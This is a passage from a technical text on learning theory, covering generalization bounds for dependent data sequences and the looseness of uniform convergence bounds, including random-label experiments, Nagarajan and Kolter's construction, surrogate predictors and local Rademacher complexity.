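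## Data drawn as a dependent sequence

Pairs that share a review depend on each other only through that review, so disjoint pairs are still independent. But in a sequence where each reviewer has read the earlier reviews, there may be no two independent examples.

### One example copied n times

Suppose a sample is made by drawing one review and copying it 10,000 times. Each copy has the right distribution, but the sample contains only one observation. A fixed classifier with a risk of 0.5 has an empirical risk of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Its risk exceeds its empirical risk by 0.5 on half of all samples, however many copies are made. A bound that shrinks with the sample size $n$ therefore needs a condition that rules out such samples.

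Symmetrization also fails on this sample. Suppose the class also contains a second classifier that always gives the opposite answer. One of the two is right about the copied review, so the largest gap is 0.5 on every sample. But the Rademacher complexity of the two classifiers is about 0.004, because 10,000 independent signs nearly cancel, and the standard theorem would put the average largest gap below 0.008. The proof breaks at the step that exchanges $z_i$ with its ghost. All 10,000 reviews in $S$ are identical before the exchange, but afterwards $S$ contains one different review among 9,999 copies, which was impossible in the original sample. The exchange therefore changes the joint distribution, so the expectation may change too.

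Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, states that the standard VC and Rademacher bounds hold unchanged for dependent data, however strong the dependence. The copied review is a counterexample. For the two opposite classifiers, the claimed Rademacher margin at 95% confidence is $0.008+0.012=0.020$, but the true gap is 0.5 every time.

Two steps of Lauer's proof fail. The first extends McDiarmid's inequality to dependent variables. The proof reveals the examples one by one and tracks the expected value of the largest gap. It bounds each change in that value by $1/n$, because replacing a single example moves the gap by at most $1/n$. But revealing an example also changes what we expect of the later ones. If every example is a copy of the same review, the first one reveals the entire sample, and for a single classifier of risk 0.5 the expected gap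 changes by 0.5 in one step. The second faulty step is the symmetrization. Lauer pairs each example with an independent ghost example $z'_i$, so each difference $\ell(h,z'_i)-\ell(h,z_i)$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. But multiplying the differences by independent random signs can change their joint distribution if they depend on one another. Here they do, because all of them contain the loss on the same copied review.

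The repository HAL lists one version of the preprint, from 20 March 2023, with no correction or withdrawal. Lauer's publication list at the LORIA laboratory omits it, but seems to include only published work. But in a later paper, *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026) call the dependence between successive data points the main difficulty, assume that it fades with time, and do not cite the preprint.

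### Measuring how fast dependence fades

A sequence is stationary if shifting it in time leaves its joint distribution unchanged. For a stationary sequence, the β-mixing coefficient measures how much the past reveals about events at least $k$ steps later:

$$\beta(k)=\sup_t\,\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{A}\big|\Pr(A\mid z_t,z_{t-1},\dots)-\Pr(A)\big|\Big].$$

The inner supremum is over all events $A$ that depend only on $z_{t+k}$ and later examples, and the expectation averages over possible pasts. The sequence is β-mixing if $\beta(k)$ tends to zero. Independent examples have $\beta(k)=0$. For the copied review, $\beta(k)$ stays near 1 for every $k$ because the past examples determine the later ones.

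Suppose each review repeats the opinion of the one before it with probability 0.9524 and reverses it otherwise. Two reviews $k$ steps apart then share the same opinion with probability $\frac12+\frac12e^{-k/10}$, so the sequence has $\beta(k)=\frac12e^{-k/10}$, which we can bound by the simpler $e^{-k/10}$. Metakalard and colleagues list other processes whose dependence decays exponentially, including linear systems that return to equilibrium after a disturbance.

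### Independent blocks

Yu's *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (1994) compared a dependent sequence with a sequence of independent blocks. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (2008) used this comparison to prove the first Rademacher bound for dependent data. The proof cuts the $n$ examples into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of length $a$, so that $n=2a\mu$.

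1. The gap on the whole sample is the average of the gap on the odd-numbered blocks and the gap on the even-numbered ones. If the largest gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, it does so on the odd blocks or on the even blocks. By stationarity both are equally likely to do so, and the probability at most doubles.
2. At least $a$ examples separate any two odd blocks. Replacing one odd block with an independent block of the same distribution changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(a)$. Making all $\mu$ blocks independent takes $\mu-1$ such replacements and costs at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$.
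3. McDiarmid's inequality now applies with the blocks as its variables. Replacing one block moves the largest gap by at most $1/\mu$.
4. Symmetrization exchanges whole blocks with ghost blocks, which leaves the joint distribution unchanged because the blocks are independent. Each block contributes an average over its $a$ positions, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. The complexity is therefore at most that of $\mu$ independent examples.

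In the normalization used for the ordinary complexity, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+2\,\mathfrak R_\mu(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a),$$

where $\mathfrak R_\mu$ is the complexity on $\mu$ independent examples. The bound requires $\delta'>0$. The effective sample size is $\mu=n/(2a)$, so short blocks are better, but blocks that are too short use up the whole failure probability $\delta$.

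With $n=100{,}000$, $\beta(a)=e^{-a/10}$ and 95% confidence, blocks shorter than 100 give no bound. The table covers longer blocks, using linear heads of norm 1, features of length at most 1 and a ramp loss with $\gamma=1$.

| Block length | Effective examples | Failure probability used up | Complexity term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.078 |
| 120 | 416 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.068 |
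| 200 | 250 | 0.000001 | 0.126 | 0.086 |

The margin for blocks of 120 is 0.166, compared with 0.010 for 100,000 independent examples. Reducing the failure probability to one in a billion has a relatively small effect here, since blocks of 270 are long enough and leave 185 effective examples.

Most of this loss comes from the block method. For a classifier that always answers "positive", the variance of the average loss over the sequence of opinions is about 20 times what it would be for independent reviews. By this measure, 100,000 reviews are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones, not 416. The block method has to make the blocks nearly independent for every possible event, which requires blocks much longer than the ten steps over which the dependence shrinks by a factor of $e$.

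Metakalard and colleagues recover a factor of two by keeping only every $a$-th example, which gives $\mu'=n/a$ nearly independent points. With $a=120$, that leaves 833 examples, and the same argument gives a margin of 0.112. Measuring the empirical risk on these 833 reviews gives a smaller bound than measuring it on all 100,000. The predictor can still be trained on all 100,000, because the bound is uniform over the predictor class.

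Metakalard and colleagues count the possible settings of a model's stored parameters and use a union bound instead of the Rademacher complexity. They tested the block and spaced-point methods on 200,000 values of a series in which each value is half the previous one plus random noise. The model had a single 32-bit parameter, and the squared loss could not exceed 36. With $a=21$ and an empirical risk of about 0.97, the block bound on the risk was 4.68 and the spaced-point bound was 1.77. The spaced-point bound also gains from an inequality that takes the variance of the loss into account, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spacing. In a harder test, on a system that switches unpredictably between three linear rules, the margins were 19.2 for the block method and 10.4 for the spaced-point method. An earlier block bound based on Rademacher complexity gave 27.8. These figures assume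 a convenient value for $\delta'$, because the team did not estimate how fast the dependence fades in that system.

The bound is much weaker when dependence fades slowly. If $\beta(a)=1/a^2$, the number of blocks $\mu$ can grow only like $n^{2/3}$, and the margin falls like $n^{-1/3}$. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's corollary for kernel classifiers gives only $n^{-1/8}$ in this case, because it bounds the total squared length of the features over all $n$ examples, although the complexity involves only $\mu$ of them. Yu's rate for classes of finite VC dimension is better: $n^{-s/(1+s)}$ when the coefficients fall slightly faster than $k^{-s}$, so even $s=1/2$ gives $n^{-1/3}$.

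The theorem also assumes that the distribution does not drift. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2017) extend the approach to mixing sequences that are not stationary.

### Risk given the past

A shop that wants to predict tomorrow's reviews cares about the expected loss given the history up to today. Zimin and Lampert (2015), in *Conditional Risk Minimization*, call this the conditional risk and contrast it with the marginal risk $R(h)$, which averages over all histories. They argue that minimizing the conditional risk should give better predictors on dependent data, because the past contains information about the next example.

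Sequential Rademacher complexity, introduced by Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari, bounds the gap between the empirical risk and the average conditional risk along the sequence:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\Big(\mathbb E[\ell(h,z_t)\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}]-\ell(h,z_t)\Big)\Big]\le2\,\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n(\mathcal F).$$

This inequality needs neither stationarity nor mixing. Its proof introduces ghosts one step at a time. At step $t$, the ghost $z'_t$ comes from the same conditional distribution as $z_t$, given the past. The two are then interchangeable, and the proof can attach a random sign $\sigma_t$ to their difference. But whichever of them enters the history influences the later examples, so the example at step $t+1$ may depend on the earlier signs. The complexity therefore has to allow for examples arranged in a binary tree, in which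 each sign decides which branch comes next:

$$\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n(\mathcal F)=\sup_{\mathbf z}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t\,f\big(\mathbf z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

The outer supremum takes the worst tree $\mathbf z$, and $\mathbf z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})$ is the example reached at step $t$ after those signs.

For example, each loss could equal 1 when a number $x$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A two-step tree could start with the example 0.5, followed by 0.25 after a plus sign or 0.75 after a minus sign.

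| Signs | Examples | Best threshold | Losses | Half the signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.3 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| −, + | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.6 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| −, − | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 1/2, the maximum for losses of 0 and 1. Thresholds have a complexity of only 3/8 on two fixed numbers, like the three classifiers in the earlier example. A deeper tree can keep halving the interval, so the sequential complexity of thresholds is 1/2 for every $n$. Their ordinary complexity on 10,000 fixed numbers is at most 0.021. Thresholds are therefore easy to learn from independent data, but the bound is vacuous for an arbitrary dependent sequence.

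Other classes have bounds that are the same as for independent data, or only slightly larger. The finite-class lemma also holds for trees, so with 1,000 allowed thresholds and 10,000 examples the sequential complexity is at most 0.019. For the scores of linear heads of norm $B$ on features of length at most $\Lambda$, it is at most $B\Lambda/\sqrt n$, as for independent data. The earlier calculation still works because the cross terms between different examples average to zero. In each cross term, the later sign is independent of the earlier sign and of both feature vectors.

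In the copied-review example, the conditional risk of $h$ after the first copy is its loss on that review, so the average conditional risk differs from the empirical risk by at most $1/n$. The bound holds, but it guarantees performance only on further copies of the same review. Language-model bounds that treat each token as a prediction from the preceding text also concern this kind of conditional risk.

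### Weak dependence without an order in time

Opinions in a social network influence one another, but the network has no natural first or last member. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, replace fading over time with a limit on total influence. Hold all examples fixed except $z_i$ and $z_j$. The influence $I_{j\to i}$ is the largest amount by which changing $z_j$ can change the probability of any event about $z_i$. Roland Dobrushin's condition, from 1968, requires that

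$$\alpha=\max_i\sum_{j\ne i}I_{j\to i}<1.$$

If each person has five friends who each influence their opinion by 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.5. With ten such friends, $\alpha$ reaches 1 and the condition $\alpha<1$ fails. This limit is sharp, since some distributions with $\alpha$ barely above 1 are extremely dependent. Two variables that are always equal already have $\alpha=1$.

Under the condition, a version of McDiarmid's inequality holds. If changing the $i$-th example moves $f$ by at most $\lambda_i$, then

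$$\Pr\big[|f-\mathbb Ef|\ge t\big]\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{(1-\alpha)t^2}{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\Big).$$

For one fixed predictor, 10,000 examples and $\alpha=0.5$, the two-sided margin at 95% confidence is 0.038, compared with 0.0136 for independent examples. The margin is wider because the exponent in the bound is one eighth as large. A factor of two comes from $\alpha$, and a factor of four comes from a looser constant that remains even at $\alpha=0$.

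The sequence of opinions above also satisfies Dobrushin's condition. Each review has two neighbours, each with an influence of about 0.4975, so $\alpha$ is 0.995, just below the limit of 1. With 100,000 reviews the two-sided margin is 0.12, considerably larger than the confidence term from the block method.

Dagan and colleagues prove that Dobrushin's condition is enough for some algorithm to learn any class of predictors of VC dimension $d$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its best predictor from about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their uniform bound needs a stricter condition, which measures influence on a logarithmic scale. Under that condition, the largest gap is on average at most a constant times the Gaussian complexity of the class. For the sequence of opinions, the stricter coefficient is about 3, but the condition requires it to be below 1, so the uniform bound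 does not apply.

### Avoiding the loss in sample size

No theorem can remove the factor of 20 from the variance of the classifier that always answers "positive". A result can avoid this factor only by bounding something other than the generalization gap of every predictor, usually how much worse the learned predictor is than the best one in its class.

In *Learning without mixing* (2018), Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved such a result for least squares in linear systems, including some that never settle down and so do not mix. A series in which each value is $\theta$ times the previous value plus independent noise of variance 1 shows why this is possible. The least-squares estimate of $\theta$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-\theta^2)/n}$. With 100,000 observations, this is 0.0027 for $\theta=0.5$ and 0.00045 for $\theta=0.99$, although dependence lasts far longer in the second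 series. The values in the second series are larger relative to the noise, so each one carries more information about $\theta$. The extra squared error on a new prediction is the squared estimation error times the variance of the series, $1/(1-\theta^2)$, so it is about $1/n$ in both cases. The theory requires the noise at each step to be unpredictable from the past, and it gives no guarantee for other estimators.

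In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann and co-authors prove a more general result for the squared loss. The main term of their bound for the predictor with the lowest empirical risk depends on the complexity of the class and on variances and covariances. The mixing time appears only in an added term that shrinks faster as $n$ grows. They require a function's root-mean-square value to be comparable, throughout the class, to a norm that gives more weight to rare large values. This excludes functions that are almost always zero but large on a few rare inputs, which a slowly changing sequence might not reach for a long time. Linear regression with inputs that rarely take extreme values satisfies the condition, and so do some classes of smooth functions.

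The usual methods multiply the number of examples needed for independent data by the mixing time, which is about how many steps the process takes to become nearly independent of its past. Andreas Maurer's *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* proves a bound that adds the mixing time instead. Roughly, if 10,000 independent examples suffice and the mixing time is 100 steps, the usual methods require a million examples and Maurer's requires little more than 10,000. The bound applies to losses that change smoothly with the data, and it requires a stationary process whose dependence fades after every possible past, not only on average.

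Some sequences never mix, even though the effect of their starting value fades quickly. One example starts at a random number between 0 and 1, and each step halves the current value and adds either 0 or 1/2, depending on a coin toss. The effect of the starting value halves at every step, so after 20 steps it is less than one in a million. But the later binary digits of each value contain the entire past. Given the starting value, only $2^k$ numbers are possible after $k$ steps, and a fresh random number would equal one of them with probability zero. Hence $\beta(k)=1$ for every $k$, and the block method gives no useful bound. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) covers Markov chains like this one, in which each value is a function of the previous value and new randomness. If the function brings any two starting points closer together and the class of predictors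 meets some regularity conditions, the paper proves a uniform bound in terms of Rademacher complexity and a learning rate for predictors that approximately minimize the empirical risk.

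## Why bounds over a whole class can be loose

Dependence between examples accounts for part of the looseness in the bounds for sequences, but a uniform bound can be far too large even for i.i.d. data. This is because it must hold for the worst predictor in the class, which training rarely returns.

### Three sources of looseness

The class may contain predictors that the training algorithm would never return. The class of Seldin's tables, which assign an answer to every student ID, has complexity 1/2, so its uniform bound is vacuous. Suppose the algorithm only finds whether even or odd birthdays are more common in the sample and assigns that answer to every ID. It can then return only two of the tables, and the union bound over those two gives a margin of 0.014 for 10,000 students.

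A composed class may also contain representations that training would almost never select. Suppose the makers of the review classifier choose among a million text encoders, each with a fixed head. Ten were trained on English text and have an error rate of about 10%. The others were trained on languages that do not occur in the reviews and have an error rate of about 50%. With 10,000 reviews, the chance that one of the others has the lowest empirical risk is negligible. The union bound gives a margin of 0.029 over all million encoders and 0.016 over the ten. The makers can use the smaller margin only if they can identify those ten before they see the data.

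Finally, Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities do not use the variance of the losses, which is low for good predictors. The variance is 0.25 for a classifier that errs half the time and 0.0099 for one that errs 1% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives both classifiers a margin of 0.012 on 10,000 reviews. A version of Chernoff's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{2R(h)\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, which is 0.0024 for the accurate classifier.

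### Networks that fit random labels

In 2016, researchers usually attributed the generalization of large networks to their restricted form and to regularization. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations by replacing the labels of image datasets with random ones and training as before. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing.

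The networks easily fitted the random labels. A small version of Google's Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with both true and random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy with random labels. Training with random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training with true ones.

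Regularization mattered less than the usual explanation implied. With true labels, removing both random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the small network's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%. With weight decay, Inception still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, although another network, AlexNet, no longer did.

These results determine the Rademacher complexity of the class almost exactly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each training image gets a wrong label (heads) or keeps its true label (tails). Measured against the true labels, a network that fits the new labels perfectly has a loss of 1 on every heads image and 0 on every tails image. With $\sigma_i=+1$ for heads, its signed average loss is the fraction of heads, about 1/2, and no predictor can have a higher one. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly this experiment when they replaced each label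 with a random class with a chosen probability. With ten classes, a probability of 0.56 makes about half the labels wrong, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption.

The complexity of the loss class is therefore about 1/2, and the term $2\mathfrak R_n$ in the standard bound is about 1. Refining the proof cannot help as long as the bound depends only on the class and the images, because the same bound would have to hold for both the gap of 0.14 with true labels and the gap of 0.90 with random ones.

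One reply is to distinguish an architecture's nominal capacity, which includes every setting of its weights, from its effective capacity, which includes only the networks that training can reach. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this does not remove the difficulty, because training that could reach only simple networks would have failed to fit the random labels. The class can still be narrowed to the networks that training is likely to return when the labels are real.

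### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

Much of the work after 2016 tried to describe such a smaller class by the size of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how the resulting bounds change with sample size. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images by a fixed margin. Doubling the sample reduced the test error by about a quarter but raised two well-known norm-based bounds by about 60%, because the weights moved further from their starting point with more data. With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell as the sample size $n$ grew, but the exponent of $n$ was about half as large as for the error. Larger classification margins at the training points than elsewhere could have explained the growth, but *Explaining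 generalization in deep learning* reports no strong evidence for this.

They then constructed a problem in which the best possible choice of class also fails.

1. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has a signal part $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/D$. The squared length of the noise part is therefore about 32.
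2. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase $y(w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2)$. The result is $w_1=2nu$ and $w_2=\sum_i y_ix_{2,i}$, where $x_{2,i}$ is the noise part of example $i$.
3. On a new input, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ in the right direction. The noise contributes a random number with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $D$ equal to one million this is about 1, so the classifier errs on about 4 inputs in 100,000.
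4. On a training input, $w_2$ contains that input's own noise, which adds another 32 in the right direction. The total is about 36, and the classifier makes no training errors.
5. Now reverse the noise part of every training input and keep the signals and labels. The 32 changes sign, the total becomes about $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. Any rule that excludes such datasets as atypical therefore excludes ordinary ones too.

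Nagarajan and Kolter use this to prove a lower bound on every two-sided uniform bound, meaning one that limits $|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)|$. They take any collection of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$ and keep only the classifiers that training returns on those samples. A two-sided bound has to hold for each of these classifiers on each of these samples. For a random $S$, each of four events has probability at most $\delta$: $S$ lies outside the collection, $S'$ lies outside it, the classifier $h_S$ trained on $S$ has risk above a small number $\varepsilon$, and $h_S$ gets some of $S'$ right. If $\delta$ is below 1/4, some sample $S$ avoids all four, and its classifier $h_S$ has risk at most $\varepsilon$ but empirical risk 1 on $S'$.

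The exact theorem holds when $D$ is at least a constant times both $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is then at most $\varepsilon$, while the tightest two-sided uniform bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The bound does not improve if we fix $w_1$ at its learned value or restrict the class to the algorithm's likely outputs, even though almost all of those outputs are excellent classifiers. A bound with a different value for each predictor also fails if it comes from a two-sided uniform argument. Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in this setting.

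This result also applies to the usual Rademacher theorem, which bounds only $R(h)-\hat R_S(h)$, because the same proof bounds $\hat R_S(h)-R(h)$ by the same $2\mathfrak R_n$. On most samples $S$, the likely outputs include the classifier trained on $S'$, which gets all of $S$ wrong. For $\delta=0.05$, the largest value of $\hat R_S(h)-R(h)$ therefore averages more than 0.8, so the complexity of the likely outputs is above 0.4, close to its maximum of 1/2. A bound based on the norm of the weights is no better. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, and with a ramp loss of $\gamma=36$, the linear-head bound on the generalization gap is 1.9 for every $n$.

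### What the theorem covers

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers only two-sided bounds on constructed problems, not deep learning in general. Some summaries claim more. Leroux and colleagues, for example, write that it proves every uniform bound over a fixed set to be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorize noise. But bad models in the set do not cause the failure of these bounds, which occurs even after every classifier with a large risk is removed. If every remaining classifier has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, then $R(h)-\hat R_S(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for all of them, so a small one-sided bound exists. The difficulty is to prove it without first knowing that the risks are small.

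For ordinary networks the evidence is experimental. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on up to 65,536 points to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the sample grew. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all the moved points wrong, although these were as typical as the originals. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified the moved points correctly, so the argument against uniform bounds no longer applied. The results also leave open whether uniform bounds work for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small distortions around the training points.

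### Bounding a nearby predictor instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the uniform bound to a different predictor. Let $\hat h$ be the learned predictor and $Q$ a surrogate, a related predictor that depends less on the details of the sample. Then

$$\mathbb E[R(\hat h)-\hat R_S(\hat h)]=\mathbb E[R(\hat h)-R(Q)]+\mathbb E[R(Q)-\hat R_S(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat R_S(Q)-\hat R_S(\hat h)].$$

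Only the middle term needs a uniform bound, and it needs one only for the possible surrogates.

Their clearest example is a simplified relative of Nagarajan and Kolter's construction. Inputs are random strings of bits, and the label indicates whether ones or zeros are in the majority. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the opposites of training strings, where every bit is flipped. Its risk is almost zero, but it misclassifies every string in the dataset of opposites, which is as likely as the original dataset. The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of each training string and redraws them at random for every prediction. It has the same average risk as the learned classifier but almost never errs on the dataset of opposites. For 1,000 strings of 100 bits, their bound on the expected gap is 0.014 when the surrogate discards 20 bits per string and about 0.00001 when it discards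 30.

The method also works for linear regression with more features than examples. The learned predictor is the shortest weight vector that fits every noisy label exactly, and the surrogate is the shortest one that fits the labels with their noise removed. Nobody could compute this surrogate in practice, but the proof requires only that it exist. Negrea and colleagues first claimed the result under weaker conditions than earlier work had used, but later corrected the proof and adopted the earlier conditions.

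The choice of surrogate determines how much uniform convergence explains. In the linear construction, setting $w_2$ to zero gives a surrogate that makes no errors, on the sample or elsewhere. The last two terms are then zero and the first is the whole risk of the learned classifier, so the proof has to bound that risk by means other than uniform convergence.

### Bounding only the predictors that fit the sample

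Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, keep the learned predictor and restrict the class differently. They study linear regression with squared loss, where the labels depend on a few signal features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each input also has a very large number of weak junk features unrelated to the label. The shortest weight vector that fits every training label uses the junk features to absorb the noise. On new inputs the junk features contribute almost nothing, so the risk approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible value, if their total variance grows more slowly than $n$.

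A two-sided bound over all weight vectors with norm at most that of the learned one is useless here, because the largest gap between training error and risk grows without limit as $n$ increases. Restricting the class to predictors that training is likely to produce fails as well. Reversing the signs of the junk features makes the predictor output the noise with the wrong sign, which doubles its errors and raises the average squared error from $\sigma^2$ to $4\sigma^2$. The largest gap is then at least $3\sigma^2$, but proving that the risk approaches $\sigma^2$ requires a gap of $\sigma^2$.

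The bound succeeds when the class contains only weight vectors that are short and have zero error on the sample, and neither condition is enough alone. Together they exclude the troublesome pairs, since a predictor that is wrong on the reversed sample does not belong to the class for that sample. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the class includes such vectors up to $\alpha$ times as long as the shortest one, the largest risk approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. A vector 10% longer than the shortest therefore has a risk of at most $1.21\sigma^2$ in the limit.

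Although the set depends on the sample, this is a standard kind of uniform bound, the one that gives the faster rate for a finite class with a perfect predictor. The difficulty is in the constants. An earlier general bound of the right form had a factor of $200{,}000\ln^3n$, but this argument needs a factor of 1. Zhou and colleagues obtained the exact constant for Gaussian data and a linear model, with the number of junk features going to infinity before $n$ does. The question is still open for practical networks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites results on both sides and concludes that the matter "remains unclear after much investigation".

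### Local Rademacher complexity

Ordinary Rademacher complexity takes its supremum over the whole class, including predictors so bad that training would not select them. It ignores low variance and cannot give a rate better than $1/\sqrt n$. Within the standard theory, *Local Rademacher complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) addresses this looseness by taking the supremum only over functions with small variance.

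For linear functions of $d$ features, we can rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1. A function with mean square at most $r$ then has a weight vector of length at most $\sqrt r$, and the feature vectors have a typical length of $\sqrt d$. The calculation for linear heads therefore bounds the complexity by $\sqrt{dr/n}$, which shrinks as $r$ does.

Suppose that a class of 0–1 losses has the same local complexity, with $d=100$ and $n$ equal to one million, and that the learned predictor makes no training errors. Ignoring constants and confidence terms, the bound for the whole class ($r=1$) limits the risk to $\sqrt{d/n}=0.01$. The predictor therefore belongs to the subclass with risk at most 0.01. For 0–1 losses the mean square equals the risk, so this subclass has complexity $\sqrt{100\times0.01/1{,}000{,}000}=0.001$, and the risk is at most 0.001. Repeating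 the step gives 0.0003, then 0.00018, and the values settle at the solution of

$$\sqrt{\frac{dr}n}=r,\qquad\text{which is}\qquad r^*=\frac dn=0.0001.$$

In general, $\psi(r)$ is any upper bound on the complexity of the functions with mean square at most $r$ such that $\psi$ never decreases and $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases. The equation $\psi(r)=r$ then has exactly one positive solution, the fixed point $r^*$. For 0–1 losses, one version of the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in the class,

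$$R(h)\le2\hat R_S(h)+12r^*+\frac{21\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

For this version, the class used in $\psi$ must also include every multiple of each loss function by a number between 0 and 1. With no training errors and 95% confidence, the bound in the example is 0.0013, compared with 0.021 from the ordinary theorem. The constants reduce the improvement from a factor of 100 to 17. For classes of VC dimension $d$, Bartlett and colleagues prove a rate of $d\ln(n/d)/n$, which is 0.0009 in this example before constants.

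The confidence term must also shrink. McDiarmid's inequality would add 0.0012 regardless of the variance, so the proof uses Talagrand's concentration inequality, whose main term is proportional to the square root of the variance. The proof assumes bounded losses, i.i.d. examples and a class fixed in advance, so localization alone does not cover a representation learned from the same sample.

The bound also doubles the empirical risk, which makes it loose for a classifier with 8% training error. When no predictor is perfect, the remedy is to work with the excess loss, which is the loss of $h$ minus that of the best predictor $h^*$ in the class. The empirical risk minimizer has an average excess loss of at most zero on the sample, so doubling it does not increase the bound. But the variance of the excess loss must be at most a constant $B$ times its mean. *Rejoinder* (2007), Vladimir Koltchinskii's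 reply to comments on a lecture about these complexities, notes that Bartlett and Mendelson call classes with this property "Bernstein classes".

Suppose $h^*$ is the true rule and annotators flip 10% of the labels at random. Where $h$ disagrees with $h^*$, the excess loss is $+1$ with probability 0.9 and $-1$ with probability 0.1. Its mean there is 0.8 and its mean square is 1, so $B=1.25$ is enough. The condition is nearly useless if the labels are almost fair coin tosses. For example, if the best rule has risk 0.499, the opposite rule has risk 0.501. The opposite rule's excess loss then has mean 0.002 and variance close to 1, so $B$ would have to be about 500. Bounded squared loss satisfies the condition whenever the class of predictors is convex.

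The uniform bound in Nagarajan and Kolter's construction stays loose even with localization. The likely outputs with risk at most $\varepsilon$ have a complexity above 0.4, so restricting the supremum to low-risk predictors still leaves the complexity above 0.4, and the fixed point is above 0.4 as well.

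## Bounds that depend on the learned predictor

Localization shrinks the class, but the bound on the generalization gap is still the same for every predictor in the smaller class. The empirical Rademacher complexity also has this limitation. It varies between samples, but for a given sample it is a single number for the whole class, so a simple predictor gets the same bound as the most complex one. An instance-dependent bound can differ between two predictors trained on the same sample.

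The union bound already allows this, because it does not have to divide the failure probability $\delta$ equally. Suppose each predictor $h$ on a list has a weight $P(h)$, fixed before the data arrive, and the weights add up to 1. Allowing $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$ in Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ on the list,

$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

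In the earlier example with a million text encoders and 10,000 reviews, the makers could divide half of the total weight among the ten English encoders and the other half among the rest. Under equal weights, every encoder has a margin of 0.029. The new weights reduce the margin to 0.017 for an English encoder and raise it only to 0.030 for any other, so a wrong guess about which encoders will do well widens the margin very little.

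The same method works for infinite classes. For example, we can group linear heads into classes of norm at most 1, 2, 4 and so on, and assign these classes failure probabilities of $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on. With features of length at most 1, a ramp loss with $\gamma=1$ and 10,000 reviews, the bound on the gap between expected and training loss is 0.034 for a learned head of norm 1 and 0.096 for one of norm 3. A single norm limit of 1,000, chosen to be safe, would make the bound vacuous for both.

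### The PAC-Bayes bound

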